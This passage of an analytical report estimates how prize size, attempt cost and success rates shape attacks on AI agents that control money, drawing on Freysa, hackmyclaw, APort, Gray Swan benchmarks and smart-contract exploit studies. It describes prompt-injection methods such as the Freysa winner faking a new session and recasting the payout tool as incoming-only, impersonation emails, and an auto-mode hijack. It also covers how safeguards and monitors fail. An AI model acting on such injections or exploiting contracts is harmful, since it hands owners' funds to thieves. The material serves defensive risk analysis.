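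Many players evidently moved on when a target resisted, because they could easily switch to another with similar rewards. A thief who wants the money in one particular wallet cannot switch, so he may persist longer than the contest players did.

### The Freysa game

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid for every attempt to win the prize, so part of their effort can be measured in dollars. The game opened on 22 November 2024 and lasted about a week. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won 47,316 dollars. The first message cost 10 dollars, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before. The Block's later coverage put the final fee at 449.22 dollars, while *0xfreysa/agent*, a post on Willison's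 software blog, put it at 444.36 dollars.

In the winning message, the player pretended to open a new session and told the agent that its tool for approving transfers was for incoming money only, so using it would not break the rule against paying out. The player then offered to contribute $100. The agent approved the "incoming" transfer, which sent the player the whole prize.

Freysa's instructions and source code were public, as Willison notes, so players could rehearse on their own copy. The copy would have been imperfect because, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *agent*, the organisers had not published the exact model and its settings. The fees do not measure any effort players spent rehearsing this way.

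A message was worth paying for if the player's chance of winning exceeded the fee divided by the prize. The first message cost 10 dollars when the prize was 3,000 dollars, so the player needed a 0.33% chance of winning. The last cost 449 dollars when the prize was 47,316 dollars, so the player needed a 0.95% chance. Attacking had become less attractive because the fee had grown 45-fold while the prize had grown only 16-fold.

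The rules kept the chance of winning needed to break even from rising much further. Each message adds 70% of its fee to the prize. After many messages, the prize grows at nearly the same rate as the fee, about 0.78% per message, so 70% of a fee is close to 0.78% of the prize. The break-even chance therefore approaches 0.78/70, or about 1.1%, and stays near there until the fee reaches its 4,500-dollar cap. Every message was worth buying for a player who put its chance of winning at 2%, but none was for a player who put it at 0.2%. One message in 482 succeeded, a rate of 0.21%.

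### What the Freysa players spent

The prize also reveals the total fees. If it started at 3,000 dollars and 70% of fees went into it, then:

total fees = (47,316 − 3,000)/0.7 ≈ 63,300 dollars

The published fee schedule gives a lower figure. Adding up 482 fees that start at 10 dollars and rise by 0.78% each time gives:

total fees = 10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1)/0.0078 ≈ 53,000 dollars

Part of the gap probably comes from exchange rates, because players paid in the cryptocurrency ether. The last fee in the schedule is 420 dollars, about 7% below The Block's figure. Raising all the fees by 7% brings the total to about 57,000 dollars. A larger starting prize could account for the rest of the gap, but Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained* also puts that prize at 3,000 dollars. A range of 53,000 to 63,000 dollars, or about 270 to 325 dollars per player, is safer than either figure alone. By the published schedule,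 the last 86 messages brought in half the money.

The Tullock formula predicts that 195 identical players would spend 99.5% of a fixed prize of 47,316 dollars, and the actual players spent between 112% and 134%. This similarity is not evidence for the contest model, because the prize consisted mostly of the players' own fees, so any game that ran this long under these rules would have produced a similar ratio.

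A fairer test takes the recycled fees into account. With *e*ᵢ again standing for one player's spending and *S* for the total, the expected profit becomes:

(*e*ᵢ/*S*) × (3,000 + 0.7*S*) − *e*ᵢ = 3,000 × *e*ᵢ/*S* − 0.3*e*ᵢ

The players are in effect competing for the organisers' 3,000 dollars, and each dollar they spend costs them 30 cents as a group. With 195 players, the model predicts total fees just under 3,000/0.3, or 10,000 dollars. The actual total was five to six times that.

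Bitcoinist quotes an observer of the transactions who found that half of the missing 30 cents, or 15% of each fee, went into buying the players a token called FAI. If the players valued those tokens at the purchase price, the group lost only 15 cents of each dollar it spent, and the predicted total doubles to about 20,000 dollars, around a third of what they actually spent.

Enjoyment and publicity probably explain some of this overspending, as they may in laboratory contests. Another likely reason is that Freysa's players paid one after another, while the formula assumes that everyone decides how much to spend at the same time. Late players saw a prize that others had already paid for, and anyone considering message 482 could win $47,000 for $449. An ordinary wallet doesn't grow with every failed attack, so Freysa's total probably overstates the fees that an equally large wallet would attract.

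### Later rounds of Freysa

None of the later rounds in which players had to outwit the agent had a larger prize than the first. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the second round paid $12,920 and the third $20,843. Alea Research reports that two more games paid $15,632 and $6,842.

The second round suggests that the fee affected how many attempts players made. The organisers capped it at 20 dollars because, according to answers they passed on to The Block, the cost had scared many people away from the first game. If the prize again started at 3,000 dollars and received 70% of the fees, players must have sent at least 700 messages to bring it to 12,920 dollars. That would be about 50% more attempts than in the first round, for roughly a quarter of the prize.

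In the third round, players had to make the agent say "I love you" within five messages, which tested a different skill. One of the later games was supposed to reward the best contribution to a guide to memes, but it ended when a player typed a nonsense phrase as a system command and set off the developers' test code. This was an easier way to win, and it relied on the software around the agent.

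A fourth round, in February 2025, had a much larger prize. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* puts it above 200,000 dollars, with more than 1,200 entries at about 0.1 ether each. But the entrants' AI stand-ins competed for influence on a private social network, and nobody had to hijack an agent that guarded the money. The round shows that a large prize can attract paying entrants, but not that it can attract attacks.

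### Several prizes in one contest

A contest run by APort Technologies in 2026 comes closer to varying only the prize. It tested the company's software, which checks an agent's payments before they go through. Players tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent break its rules at five levels of difficulty. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports how many attempts each level received.

| Level | Prize, in dollars | Attempts |
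|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 709 |
| 2 | none | 938 |
| 3 | 500 | 578 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,293 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 853 |

The 5,000-dollar level received fewer attempts than the practice level before the first prize. Between levels 3 and 5, the prize rose tenfold but attempts rose only 48%. Almost 98% of all attempts came in the launch week, so news of the contest probably affected the number of attempts at least as much as prize size did.

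The levels differed in their payment rules as well as their prizes. At level 5, the bank allowed no payments, and APort's software blocked any that the agent requested. Nobody won the 5,000 dollars, and players who realised that persuading the agent wasn't enough had good reason to stop. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), an earlier paper on the same contest, gives a success rate of 74.6% where the model was the main defence. That figure may be too high, because the contest's software counted a completed payment as a win, even though some levels allowed payments to approved recipients.

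### Six thousand emails and no winner

In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and offered a prize to the first person who could get the secrets out by email. He called the contest hackmyclaw, after OpenClaw, the software that ran the assistant. Fiu used the model Claude Opus 4.6, and its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions telling it never to reveal the file or run commands from emails.

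*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent Fiu 4,000 emails within three days. They posed as auditors, as the software's administrator and as Fiu's future self. Fake support tickets and other plausible requests came closer to succeeding than crude commands, but none worked. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that, by the end, about 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts without success.

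The prize rose from 500 to 1,000 dollars on 26 February, according to hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026). Most of the emails had arrived by then. The contest had reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News in its first days, which clearly did more to attract attackers than doubling the prize.

Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version of the model, gave way in 0.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest. At that rate, 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 successes. The newer model may well be harder to trick, but the contests differed in several other ways that also favoured Fiu:

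- Gray Swan's players saw the agent's response at once and could adjust. Fiu read its mail every few hours and didn't answer failed attempts, so a sender learned almost nothing from them.
- The rules banned mass mailing and any route other than email. Most people sent only a few messages, whereas the leading Gray Swan players made thousands of attempts.
- Fiu received so many attacks that it became suspicious. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping messages, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around email 500 it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An ordinary inbox would have hidden a single malicious email among harmless ones.
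- A win required Fiu to send out a secret despite instructions never to reveal it. Many of Gray Swan's settings asked for an action close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read.

Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Willison sees the result as a sign that vendors' training against injections is working, but he still advises against relying on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage. The contest is weak evidence of what 1,000 dollars would buy from a specialist, because nothing suggests that a specialist spent a week on it.

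### Why the contests give no scaling law

The contests don't show the consistent relationship between prize size and number of attempts that a scaling law would predict.

| Contest | Prize money, in dollars | People | Attempts | Prize money per attempt, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | 171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 0.10 |
| Freysa, first round | 47,316 | 195 | 482 | 98 |
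| Gray Swan, indirect injection | 40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 0.15 |
| APort | 6,500 | 1,128 sessions | 4,371 | 1.49 |
| hackmyclaw | 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 | 0.17 |

The hackmyclaw contest offered $1,000 and attracted about as many people as Gray Swan did with $171,800. Freysa's prize was slightly larger than the indirect-injection contest's, but Freysa's players made less than 1/500 as many attempts. The most likely reason is that each attempt on Freysa cost between $10 and $449, while Gray Swan's players could try for free.

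The two Gray Swan contests are the most alike. The spring contest had 4.3 times the prize money and 6.6 times the attempts, so if prize money alone explained the difference, attempts would grow with the prize raised to the power of 1.3. The Tullock model with a fixed number of players gives a power of 1, and bug bounty studies found that a 10% larger reward brings only about 2% more reports. But an exponent can be calculated from any two contests, and these two also differed in length, models, settings and the kinds of attack they allowed. Both offered 86 dollars in prize money per participant, so the larger pool may just have paid for a larger event.

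The prize money per target was also small. The spring contest had at least 924 combinations of model and setting, so it offered less than 190 dollars for each. The indirect-injection contest offered about 90 dollars per target. Extrapolating to a single agent that controls 1 million dollars would go thousands of times beyond the data.

A cleaner experiment would give separate groups of players the same agent, fee, feedback and publicity, and randomly assign each group a prize of $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The organisers would have to record the hours players spent, including practice on copies of the agent, as well as the messages they sent. They would also have to stop the groups from sharing attacks, which would be hard because a player in the $100 group could sell a good one to someone in the $10,000 group.

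## Measuring how an attacker's chances grow with more attempts

Contests show how many attempts people make, but an owner also needs the attack success rate, *q*, to calculate the expected number of thefts. AI developers publish this rate in several forms: the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, or the chance of a success within 10, 15 or 200 attempts. In one test of Claude Opus 5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7% of scenarios, so using the wrong figure can change the break-even stake more than tenfold.

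### Independent attempts

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *q*, however the earlier ones went, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Therefore:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of attempts, whereas in the spending models it was a dollar amount. If *q* is 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300.

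In Anthropic's 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within 10 attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% within 100, which is far too high.

Other results deviate in the same direction. The table includes figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, and figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The Claude models had no added safeguards in any of these tests.

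| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.5% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

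### Easy targets and closed ones

The formula fails because it assumes all targets are equally hard. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and 0.54% on average, a rate that matches none of the 14. At 5 dollars an attempt, the average implies a break-even stake of about 930 dollars, compared with about 67 dollars in the scenario where attacks succeeded.

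When some targets are easier to breach than others, the measured success rate is always lower than the formula predicts, as long as the chance of success against each target stays the same from one attempt to the next. Extra attempts add little against easy targets, because an earlier attempt has usually succeeded, or against very hard ones, because almost every attempt fails.

A simple model has two groups. A share *s* of targets is open and gives way with probability *a* on each attempt, while the rest never give way:

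success within *k* attempts = *s* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ)

If 63% of targets are open and each attempt on them has a 7.5% chance of succeeding, the model gives success rates of 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These rates almost exactly match the figures for Opus 4.5.

A smoother alternative lets *q* vary continuously from target to target, following a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and the average *q* is α/(α + β). The chance that all *k* attempts fail is then a product of *k* factors:

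β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *k* − 1)/(α + β + *k* − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards 1 because a target that has withstood many attempts is probably a hard one. With α at about 0.37 and β at about 7.4, this model matches the Opus 4.5 figures for 1 and 100 attempts. However, it predicts a 27.5% chance of success within 10 attempts, so the two-group model fits better.

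The two models' predictions differ most where there are no data. For 1,000 attempts, the two-group model still predicts 63%, while the beta model predicts 84%. Choosing between the two spending curves for attackers who pay in advance poses the same problem. An attacker faces the slower of those curves if success rates follow an exponential distribution, with many hard targets and a few easy ones, and he doesn't know which kind he has picked.

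The average success rate *q* is enough to estimate the results of a mass attack. If 10,000 agents each read an injection once and the average *q* is 4.7%, the attacker can expect 470 victims, however unevenly the risk is spread across agents. When an attacker keeps trying the same agent, the average gives an estimate that is too low if that agent is vulnerable and too high if it is highly resistant. Owners usually don't know which kind they have, so they should plan for a vulnerable one.

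The thief doesn't know either, but he learns from his failures. In the two-group model, if each attempt costs $5, he should give up after 72 failures for a $10,000 prize and after 131 for a $1 million prize. By the 72nd attempt he would have broken into more than 99% of open targets, so his giving up protects almost none of them.

The assumption that the other targets never fail may also be wrong. If one in 10,000 attacks on them succeeded, the success rate within 100 attempts would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, which a benchmark could easily miss. But breaking into one would cost 50,000 dollars on average, which is worthwhile for a thief who expects to take a million. Tests with 100 attempts are therefore least informative about the agents that control the most money.

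### Results by model and setting

The newer Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote in Gray Swan's contests and that worked on several models. In July 2026, when it had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5 (2.0%). The most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic, while attacks on the weakest version of GPT-5.6 succeeded 43.9% of the time.

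Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. On the larger benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of attacks. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on and the Claude models without their protections against injection, so the gap between the developers may be larger than the difference between these figures.

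OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. In these tests, 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.21% against Astra. If the cost per attempt were the same, the stake at which an attacker breaks even would be 18 times higher for Astra.

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that searches for effective attacks and improves with training. Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. For coding, Anthropic reports results from an older version of Shade and from a stronger one that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. In the browser test, Anthropic replays attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, ten times in each of 110 scenarios.

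The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. All four models reasoned before acting. In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which check tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Coding, older attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
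|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 → 2.05 | 56.87 → 12.80 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 2.64 → 0 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 → 2.42 | 86.87 → 34.09 | 2.50 → 1.93 | 6.04 → 0.09 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 → 0.39 | 90.93 → 18.21 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 2.09 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 19.47 → 15.76 | 2.25 → 1.46 | 0.28 → 0 |

No setting is reliably the safest, because a model's weakest setting depends on which attacks are used to test it. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% in coding and zero for other tool use. By contrast, most of Shade's coding attacks succeeded, and almost none of its computer-use attacks did.

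The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure a different model, because Anthropic's filter against hacking passes suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked, so every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The owner still has to use the attack success rate for the whole system, since an attacker can steal through whichever model answers.

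The share of attacks that safeguards stop also varies by model. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Sonnet 5. Perhaps the injections that can fool Sonnet 5 are also harder for the probes to detect. Applying the 80% reduction to Sonnet 5 would have given a predicted success rate of 3.9%, when the actual rate was 15.76%. Multiplying the failure rates of separate defences gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently.

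The attack success rates that developers report can change without a new attack. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.39% of computer-use attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning off. Gray Swan later found that a default setting had left reasoning on in those runs. The corrected rate was 3.57%, about nine times as high.

### What a record of failures can prove

A test with no successes doesn't show that *q* is zero, but it does limit how large *q* can plausibly be. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the chance of that result was (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives:

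*q* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *q* were above 3/*n*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts would be less than 5%, so *q* is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The 6,000 failed emails in the hackmyclaw contest imply that *q*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The break-even stake would then be at least $10,000 if each attempt cost $5, but it could be as low as $200 if each email cost 10 cents.

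That bound also assumes 6,000 independent attempts, but people who read about the same contest on the same forum had many of the same ideas. If their emails amounted to 200 different attacks, the bound would be 1.5%. The agent also became suspicious after a few hundred emails, and counting only the first 300 gives a bound of 1%. Even that bound applies only to attackers like these amateurs. However many of them fail, their failures don't limit the success rate of a specialist who rehearses for a month on a copy of the agent.

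The rule also applies to scenarios. In the browser test with full safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios or against Fable 5.1 in 110. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, up to 2.3% of similar situations could still be open to attack for Opus 5, and up to 2.7% for Fable 5.1. With only 14 computer-use scenarios, the upper limit would be 19% even if every attack failed (using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for samples this small). Repeating the attacks more often in each scenario would barely reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from untested situations.

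A few successful attacks raise the upper limit only moderately, to about 4.7/*n* with one success and 6.3/*n* with two. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 computer-use attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.23%, three times the measured rate. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times in the same test, and Anthropic says the difference between the two models is indistinguishable from noise.

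### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Known attacks stop working as developers train against them. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. For the current benchmark, Anthropic leaves out the results of models that contestants attacked directly, because many of the attacks suit those models and they tend to do worse. The remaining models face only attacks written for other targets. Their results therefore give a reasonable *q* for an attacker who reuses known attacks, but underestimate it for one who develops attacks against the specific model.

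Nasr and colleagues found that the attack success rate against some defences jumped from as little as 1% to over 95%. At 5 dollars an attempt, that lowers the break-even stake from 500 dollars to about 5, excluding the cost of the search itself. The two versions of Shade show a similar jump with a newer model. Against the same Opus 5 model with probes, the stronger version raised the success rate from 0.39% to 18.21%, which would lower the break-even stake from about 1,280 dollars to 27.

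Anthropic considers tests with the stronger attacker useful as stress tests but far more favourable to attackers than real conditions. Gray Swan optimised this attacker on the same 40 scenarios used to test it. Real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment, and repeated attempts may get them caught. This objection is good for a company's internal agent with its own instructions and tools, but weaker for a popular coding agent, which attackers can install and practise on without being monitored.

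Tests can also be too hard on the model. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, one of the attack methods receives a score from the model showing how close it came to succeeding, which a real attacker would rarely get. Google uses strong attacks on purpose, because success against weak ones is poor evidence that a model is secure. But the injection also has to extract private information from conversations the attacker knows nothing about, so an attack that works on only one conversation scores badly.

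The cost and the success rate must also refer to the same attempt. SecurityWeek reports that one of Google DeepMind's adaptive attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time in an email scenario with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% with Gemini 2.5. That attack generates many candidates, discards the ones that fail and refines the rest until one works. Its success rate should therefore be paired with the cost of the whole search, not the cost of one email. If the search cost the same for both models, the break-even stake was only 1.9 times as high for Gemini 2.5.

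When attackers learn from earlier attempts, their success rate can also rise faster than the formula for independent attempts predicts, as may have happened with some models in the indirect-injection contest. A curve measured with fixed attacks can't show this, because later attempts don't use anything learned from earlier ones.

### A setting that scored zero

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode an automated check, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm tried 72 indirect injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding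 agent, with a similar check switched on.

By the rule of three, 720 independent failures give an upper limit of 0.42% for *q*. But if each scenario gives nearly the same result every time, the test amounts to 72 attempts, and the limit is about 4%.

The attacks were also a weak test of auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Opus 4.7, and only 0.09% (about two in 2,160 attempts) worked on the newer Claude models, even without safeguards. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing to block.

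On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. When a user asked the agent to summarise a website, he got it to run his code in 60 to 80% of tries. His samples were small. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five.

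Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the 0.42% limit, and also above 4%, so small samples don't explain the contradiction. The two tests measured different attackers. Trajectory Labs ran a varied set of attacks built for an older model, while Rehberger designed a chain of steps for this particular agent and setting. The 720 failures are more relevant to an owner worried about bulk attacks, and Rehberger's five runs are more relevant to one whose agent is worth a specialist's time.

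His attack may not have been a prompt injection. Willison (2026) first presented it as one, then agreed with a commenter that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attacker had set up an environment that made ordinary-looking steps dangerous. In some runs, the agent detected the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The label doesn't matter for the estimate, because if *q* counts only cases in which the model disobeys, it leaves out other attacks that take the same money.

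Anthropic had not publicly responded when The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* appeared. In its earlier announcement of auto mode, Anthropic said that the system does not eliminate risk and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether prompt injection is nearly solved

According to wunderwuzzi, Boris Cherny of Anthropic has argued that layers of defence could reduce the success rate of unseen indirect injections to about zero. The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, but its article notes that the zero rate requires auto mode. It also says OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison and Rehberger think the only safe course is to run agents in an isolated environment with limited network access and no access to valuable passwords.

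Optimists can point to real progress. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, released later the same year. The optimists' best evidence is Fable 5.1's record against the stronger version of Shade. The published figures imply that about 89% of the attacks answered by Opus 4.8 succeeded, while none of the 2,826 answered by Fable 5.1 did. Selection may explain part of that difference, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have carried the most dangerous attacks. The evidence would be even more convincing if Gray Swan trained an attacker on Fable 5.1 itself and its attacks also failed.

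Pessimists point to the architecture, which has no hard boundary between instructions and data, and to the record of tests, where rates near zero have repeatedly jumped once someone built a better attack. The test record is the better reason for doubt. The missing boundary means only that nobody can guarantee a *q* of zero, and *q* could still be one in a billion, which would be as good as a guarantee for most purposes. In coding without safeguards, the older version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts in July and 2.68% in the later card, where Opus 4.8 answered more than half of the requests. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93%.

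An owner can make a decision without settling the dispute. If each attempt costs 5 dollars, attacking an agent with 100 dollars to steal loses money on average when *q* is below 5%, and several current models achieve that in browser and computer-use tests. For an agent with 1 million dollars to steal, *q* must be below one in 200,000. Showing that by the rule of three would take 600,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, by attackers as capable as those that much money attracts. Of the browser and computer-use tests, the largest on a single model had 8,000 attempts.

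## Adjusting for attacks that AI makes cheaper

The break-even stake is *c*/*q*, so it falls whenever AI makes an attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 0.2% of the time. Attacking then pays if the thief can extract more than $500. If the same attempt costs a thirteenth as much a year later, the break-even stake drops to about $38, so a test report can go out of date even if nobody finds a new attack technique. Keeping the break-even stake at $500 would require *q* to fall to about 0.015%. Testers would need 1,500 attempts without a success to support the original *q* by the rule of three, and 19,500 to support the lower one.

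### How fast the price of an attempt falls

The factor of 13 comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Roodman and Bye (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

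When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. If the cost of attacks follows the same pattern, attacks that only the newest models can carry out will get cheaper fastest.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, while running the best available models costs 3 to 18 times more each year because they are larger and reason for longer. Both trends help attackers. A thief who targets small wallets can buy last year's performance for very little, which lowers *c*, and one who wants a million dollars can pay more per attempt for the best model, which raises *q*.

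Exam questions are an imperfect guide to the price of an attack, and Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers should not be read as exact. An attempt also has costs that cheaper computing doesn't reduce, such as fees and banned accounts. If these come to *h* dollars per attempt and computing comes to *m*, then after *t* years:

break-even stake = (*h* + *m*/13ᵗ)/*q*

The table applies this to the $1 attempt with a *q* of 0.2%.

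| Share of the cost that is computing | Now | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 | $139 | $38 | $3 |
| 90% | $500 | $175 | $85 | $53 |
| 50% | $500 | $319 | $269 | $251 |

If half the cost is fees and accounts, the break-even stake never falls below $250, however cheap computing gets. Labour is a less reliable obstacle than fees, because a model can take over writing emails or studying a target. An owner should count labour as part of *h* only if the attacker still needs a person to do it.

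### What AI attackers can steal from smart contracts

The best data on the cost and revenue of AI attacks come from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. Their code and balances are public, so researchers can copy the blockchain and measure how many dollars an attacker would have taken. Attackers rob these contracts by exploiting mistakes in the code, so the success rates don't apply to prompt injection.

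Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent receives a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain, and has an hour to write a program that steals from the contract. The benchmark leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, broke 207 of the 405 and took $550 million in simulated funds.

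Some of those models may have read about the thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of them, for $4.6 million.

Two flaws accounted for 92% of that money, which leaves an average of about $22,000 for each of the other 17. GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting one of the two, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw. Opus 4.5 took more because it drained every pool of money that contained the vulnerable token. A more capable attacker can therefore raise *V* as well as *q*, but both thefts would count equally in a success rate.

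The amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and had almost no relationship to how complex its code was. The sample contains only contracts that somebody had already robbed, so it can't show how many large contracts resisted attack or whether they are harder to rob than small ones. The agents also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, and some of the thefts may need more capital than a thief could borrow.

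### What it cost to find a new flaw

The benchmark can't show whether such attacks are profitable, because the researchers knew in advance that every contract had a flaw. So in October 2025 they ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts, keeping those that issued a standard kind of token, had traded recently, had published their source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The researchers also reported the cost for GPT-5.

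| GPT-5's scan | Total | Per contract scanned | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Computing cost | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | 8 cents | $109 |

The cost per flaw is again *c*/*q*. A scan cost $1.22 and about one in 1,400 succeeded, so the break-even stake was $1,738. Two successes are too few for a precise rate, so the true break-even stake could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. The $218 profit leaves out the researchers' time, and would pay for about two hours of it at the specialist's wage of $100 an hour used earlier.

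One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500, and the other was worth less than the average cost of finding a flaw. The first could have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against the token, and an attacker who scanned continuously could have found it then.

Xiao and colleagues expected the cost per flaw to fall sharply. Across four generations of Claude models released within about six months, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% (a chart caption in the same article says 66%). An attacker could therefore produce about three times as many exploits for the same money. If that pace lasted a year, the same money would buy 9 to 11 times as many, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates shouldn't be multiplied, because the price of reaching a score already reflects how many tokens a model uses.

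But these token counts cover only successful runs. Most of the scan's cost came from contracts where GPT-5 found nothing, and failed runs may not get cheaper at the same rate. Attackers could reduce that waste by using contracts' histories to skip those least likely to have a flaw.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark in May using 12 thefts reported since the start of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This total isn't comparable with the earlier $4.6 million because the contracts were different.

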